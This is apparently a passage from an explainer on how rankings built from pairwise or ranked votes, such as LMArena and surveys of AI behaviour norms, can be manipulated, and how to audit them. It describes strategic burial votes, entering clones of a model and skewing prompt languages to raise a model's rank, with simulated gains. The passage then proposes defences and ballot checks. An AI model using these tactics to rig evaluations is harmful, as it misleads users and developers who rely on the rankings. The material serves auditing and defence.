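On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena), a visitor types a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, so its ranking is roughly a Borda count. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Borda count's known weaknesses also affect LMArena. Using a public set of more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models, they tried to promote each model in turn by adding up to 10,000 votes, or up to ten extra models, and recomputing the scores.

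One simple voting strategy is to vote for the favourite when it is in the pair and for the weaker model when it is not. Voting for the weaker model is a form of burial, like choosing R over B to help V. This strategy raised models by up to 15 places. A slower method, which works out before each vote which answer would help the favourite more, raised them by up to 20 places and moved 23 of the 55 models up by more than ten. Many models could gain two or three places if fewer than 2% of all votes were manipulated.

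To test the effect of added options, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the existing model whose copies would help the favourite most. Such a model usually loses to the favourite but beats the favourite's rivals. Adding ten copies raised one model by 15 places, from 19th to 4th, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

People can also promote a model without voting dishonestly, by choosing what to ask. Models differ in how well they handle each language, so supporters can write all their prompts in the language in which their favourite does best. Extra votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Adding copies and skewing the prompts together raised one model by 45 places, nearly the length of the ranking, although only nine models gained more than ten places.

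Votes or copies moved a model most easily when many others scored just above it, because a small rise in score then took it past several of them. Prompts moved a model furthest when the data held few earlier votes in its best language. The effort needed, like the burial threshold, grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes. When the researchers varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, manipulating the same share of votes produced about the same gain. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000.

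These results come from calculations on recorded votes. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change the live rankings, for ethical reasons. Their results for strategic voting assume that voters know which models they are judging.

### Entering the same model twice

A company can also gain from entering copies of its own model, even if everybody agrees about which models are better. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains this as a lottery. Each copy collects its own votes, so some copies rank higher than others by chance, and the company can advertise the highest. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of finishing first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

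Hays and colleagues simulated the effect of adding copies of a model, treating the scores that Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. In some categories, one extra copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer, and almost disappeared for the very best and very worst models.

You-Rank-We-Rank, a proposed remedy for the advantage of entering copies, asks each company to rank its own models in advance. The site then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,480 and the second 1,510, the site lowers the second to 1,480. The company's best score is always that of the copy it ranked first, so the other copy no longer gives it an extra chance at a high score.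 In the simulations, the gains from copying fell to about zero on average, though a few models still rose by up to two places. The rankings also became more accurate, unless companies ordered their own models very badly.

The mechanism has gaps. A company might misreport its order to protect a model that competes in a separate category. On a live site, it could also enter copies one at a time, ranking each new one above the last until one did well. More importantly for a ranking of norms, Hays and colleagues assume that all voters share one scale of quality. On the sincere ballots with V2, everyone ranks V above V2, so V's sponsor would report that order, the mechanism would change nothing, and V would still beat B.

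### What carries over to a ranking of norms

Some of the leaderboard figures overstate the danger to a public survey. Companies can keep entering models on a leaderboard, and Hays and colleagues note that customers and investors treat the rankings as a sign of quality. A developer running a survey can stop new options from being added, and paid panel members have little to gain from the result. Leaderboard scores are also so close that, when Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. In a slate of three, an option can overtake at most two others. The 11 buriers in the example falsify 11 of the 300 pairwise choices in 100 rankings, or 3.7%, and move V up by one place.

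The form of the ballot also affects how voters can manipulate the result. A visitor to a leaderboard judges one pair at a time, can vote repeatedly and may skip pairs that don't help. Someone who submits one complete ranking can't do any of this, but can always bury the main rival. First place also matters more in a ranking of norms than on a leaderboard if the winning norm becomes the rule for every user.

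If people judge behaviours through sample conversations, skewed samples can cause the same problem as skewed prompts. Participants might welcome a chatbot's opinion about a new bypass but object to one about abortion, so whoever picks the samples can influence the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts and giving each group equal weight. A developer can do the same with conversation topics, and should fix the list of topics before anyone votes.

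### Harmonic points

To guard against copies, Fleisig and colleagues propose giving less weight to the lower places. They borrow the idea from Nauru, which has used harmonic or Dowdall points (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) to elect its parliament since 1971. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature*, an entry in a database of election laws, explains that the rule assumes voters care more about their higher choices than their lower ones. Voters in Nauru must rank every candidate.

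Fleisig and colleagues adapted the points to a leaderboard by ranking the models on their head-to-head results and weighting the models' wins by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. They then blended these weights with the ordinary ones.

| Share of harmonic weighting | Largest gain from ten copies | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 places | 2.74 places |
| 50% | 10 places | 2.63 places |
| 75% | 8 places | 2.81 places |
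| 100% | 12 places | 4.39 places |

The researchers prefer the 75% blend, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly raises the average gain. Full harmonic weighting makes the typical model easier to promote. The experiment is only indirect evidence about harmonic ballots, because it weights each model by one common ranking, whereas Nauru's rule uses each voter's own ranking.

On the running example, harmonic points can be compared with the Borda count directly.

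| Ballots | Borda count | Harmonic points |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | B 140, V 130, R 30 | B 70, V 70, R 43.3 |
| 11 of V's supporters bury B | V 130, B 129, R 41 | V 70, B 68.2, R 45.2 |
| V2 added, sincere ballots | V 230, B 195, V2 130, R 45 | V 70, B 62.5, V2 39.6, R 36.3 |
| All 85 supporters of V and B bury | R 115, B 95, V 90 | V 63.3, B 62.5, R 57.5 |

When everyone votes sincerely, B now ties instead of winning, and a single burier is enough to elect V. Adding the clone still works. The only clear improvement is that mutual burial no longer elects R, because 85 second places are worth much less than before.

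With three options, harmonic points give the same order as a scale of 4, 1 and 0, whereas the Borda count is equivalent to 4, 2 and 0. Harmonic points therefore halve the value of a second place, which produces the tie because B has 60 second places to V's 40. Nauru's law would settle the tie in B's favour by deducting the points that each tied candidate got from last places. V would lose the 5 points it got from R's supporters, while B would lose none.

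Besides acting as a defence, harmonic points therefore favour options with strong support over those with broad acceptance. A developer who mainly wants a compromise that most people can accept should use a different defence.

### Checking the ballots

A developer can run most of the following checks on complete rankings with a short program. Before the vote, the developer should write down the checks and what will follow from each failure. Otherwise it could keep looking for a failure until it had an excuse to reject a result it disliked.

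#### Recount without the losing options

The developer removes each losing option from every ballot in turn, moves the options below it up a place and counts again. If the winner changes, the result depends on an option that didn't win. For example, when 11 of V's supporters bury B, V wins by a point, but if R is removed from the same ballots, B wins 55 to 45.

Removing one option at a time can miss a group of clones. Suppose the slate contains V, V2 and V3, and everyone ranks them in that order with nothing in between. V beats B by 330 points to 250. V still wins if the developer removes either V2 or V3, but B wins if both are removed. The developer should also recount with only one option from each group of similar options, and with each losing group removed entirely.

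Fleisig and colleagues ran this kind of recount on the LMArena data, leaving out one family of models at a time. A family's presence moved other models by as many as four places relative to one another. Removing a family also removes many votes, so they compared the effect with that of deleting the same number of votes at random. The loss of votes explained only some of the movement. Complete rankings don't need this correction, since every ballot still orders the remaining options.

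If the decisive option is a duplicate under the test written in advance, the developer should drop it and accept the recount. If it is a real alternative, its effect on the result doesn't necessarily mean anyone did anything wrong, and the developer can ask a new sample to choose between the two possible winners.

#### Add a clone of each leading option

In this test, the developer adds an imaginary clone of one of the leading options directly below it on every ballot and recounts. B fails in the example because a clone of V lets V gain 45 points on B, which is more than B's lead. If 70 of the 100 ballots ranked B above V, again with no option between them, B would lead by 40 points. Each clone of V would reduce that lead by 30 points, so B would still beat V after one clone but not after two.

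Most close results will fail this check, so a failure is no reason to reject a result. A failure shows how much the result depends on who controls the slate, so the check is most useful on pilot ballots, before the slate is final. A developer whose pilot fails should close the slate to late additions, have someone independent look for near-copies, or adopt Black's rule, under which V2 makes no difference in the example.

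#### Find the smallest successful burial

For each challenger, the developer takes the ballots that rank it above the winner and moves the winner to the bottom of them one at a time, starting with the ballots that rank the winner highest. The developer recounts after each change and notes how many ballots had to change before a different option won. In the example, it took 11 ballots.

An open poll needs a higher number than a closed panel. If the number is too low, the developer can collect more ballots from a random sample or use a rule with a pairwise check. The developer can also run SVVAMP, the software Durand used to test film ratings and elections, to see whether a coalition could change the result by other means.

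A result can also be fragile when every voter is honest. If a developer repeatedly drew 100 ballots at random from the sincere ones, putting each back before the next draw, V would lead in about 13% of the samples. For large sets of pairwise votes, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick way to find a few votes whose removal would change the winner. The method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the change.

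Removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, it took 92 of 3,355. The search for such votes can miss some fragile rankings, but any change it finds is real. In the example, V would win only if 11 of the 100 ballots were missing, all from people who prefer B. If a few ballots decide a result, the developer should report a near-tie and collect more ballots.

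#### Compare the Borda and Condorcet winners

An option that beats every other head to head should normally win the Borda count too. The next table applies this comparison and the recounts to several sets of ballots, including the one in which 51 people rank V, B, R and 49 rank B, R, V.

| Ballots | Borda winner | Removing these changes the winner | Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | B | Nothing | B |
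| 11 of V's supporters bury B | V | R | B |
| V2 added | V | V2 | B |
| V2 and V3 added | V | V2 and V3 together | B |
| 51 against 49 | B | R | V |
| All 85 supporters of V and B bury | R | Nothing | R |

When the Borda result differs from the head-to-head majorities, the developer can't tell from the ballots whether the cause is a real compromise or burial. It should therefore follow the rule it announced and publish the head-to-head majorities beside the result.

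Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner to compare with. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls on a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Surveys with few voters can easily produce head-to-head ties, so a developer should first check whether a difference of one or two ballots would produce a Condorcet winner. If not, it has to use the fallback it chose beforehand.

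The last row of the table is the most worrying, because mutual burial passes every check. A separate vote between R and either rival would reveal the problem, since nobody can gain by misreporting a preference when there are only two options and the majority wins. If people answered honestly, R would lose by 85 to 15. When an option wins with few first places, as R does with 15, the developer should hold such a vote with a new random sample before adopting the option.

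#### Look for unusual ballots

A single V, R, B ballot doesn't prove burial, but a change in how many people submit that ranking may be evidence of it. If hardly any of V's supporters put B last in a closed pilot and 24% do so in the open vote, an organised campaign is a plausible explanation. Other signs include many identical rankings arriving within minutes, several ballots from one device, and written reasons that contradict the ranking. For leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, because honest votes on unrelated models should have mixed effects.

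None of these signs is conclusive. In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the runner-up lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A language model judge labelled both preferences atypical, but the voters may have been sincere. In the laboratory experiments, people who had nothing to gain still cast many insincere ballots.

A developer should delete only ballots that break a rule it published beforehand, such as a ban on voting twice. It can recount without the ballots that are only suspicious to see whether the winner changes. If it does, a new vote by a closed, randomly selected panel is fairer than deleting those ballots, because deleting them would let the developer choose the result.

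#### Publish the rules, then the ballots

Before voting starts, the developer should publish the slate, the ballot form and the scoring rule, including how it will treat blanks, ties and duplicates. After voting closes, it should publish the anonymous rankings so outsiders can repeat the count and every check. If they get different totals, the developer has to find the error and correct the result. If the slate or the rule changed after voting began, the developer should rerun the vote.

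Publishing complete rankings of a long slate could let a campaign check whether its supporters followed instructions. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so the campaign could give each supporter a unique order for the unimportant options and later look for it in the published data. Three options allow only six rankings, so many people will share each one. For a long slate, the developer can publish only the head-to-head totals and let an independent auditor see the ballots.

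### OpenAI's released rankings

Nobody appears to have published such checks on the rankings OpenAI released with CoVal, although Hitzig and colleagues released the raw data partly so that others could try different ways of combining it. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, treating 319 of the prompts as four-option elections. Participants ranked the responses and could also mark them as unacceptable.

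Dong and colleagues ask which response or responses society should permit. One of their standards protects minorities by letting a group block a response that all its members find unacceptable and rank low enough for the group's size. With four responses, a group of just over a quarter of the participants can block one that they all rank last. In 50 of the 319 elections, a rule that permits whatever at least half of the participants accept would have permitted a response that a minority could block.

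The study assumes truthful answers and doesn't test burial, clones or removed options. Its minority standard would reward burial, because with three options a group needs just over a third of the voters to block one. For example, 34 of V's 45 supporters could block B by ranking it last and marking it unacceptable. Dong and colleagues leave incentives to future work.

A researcher could run most of the checks above on the released data. After cleaning, it covers 986 prompts, with an average of about 17 people rating each criterion. With so few raters, a failure on one prompt would mean little, but across hundreds of prompts the researcher could measure how often removing a losing response changes the winner, and whether this happens more often when two of the four responses say nearly the same thing.

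The rankings could also serve as a baseline for unusual ballots. The participants had little reason to bury anything, since their rankings would not decide a rule. The share who ranked their favourite's strongest rival last would therefore show how often honest people submit a ballot that looks like burial. Some participants' marks of unacceptability conflicted with their own rankings, and Dong and colleagues had to adjust their methods as a result. The same data could therefore also show how common innocent contradictions are.
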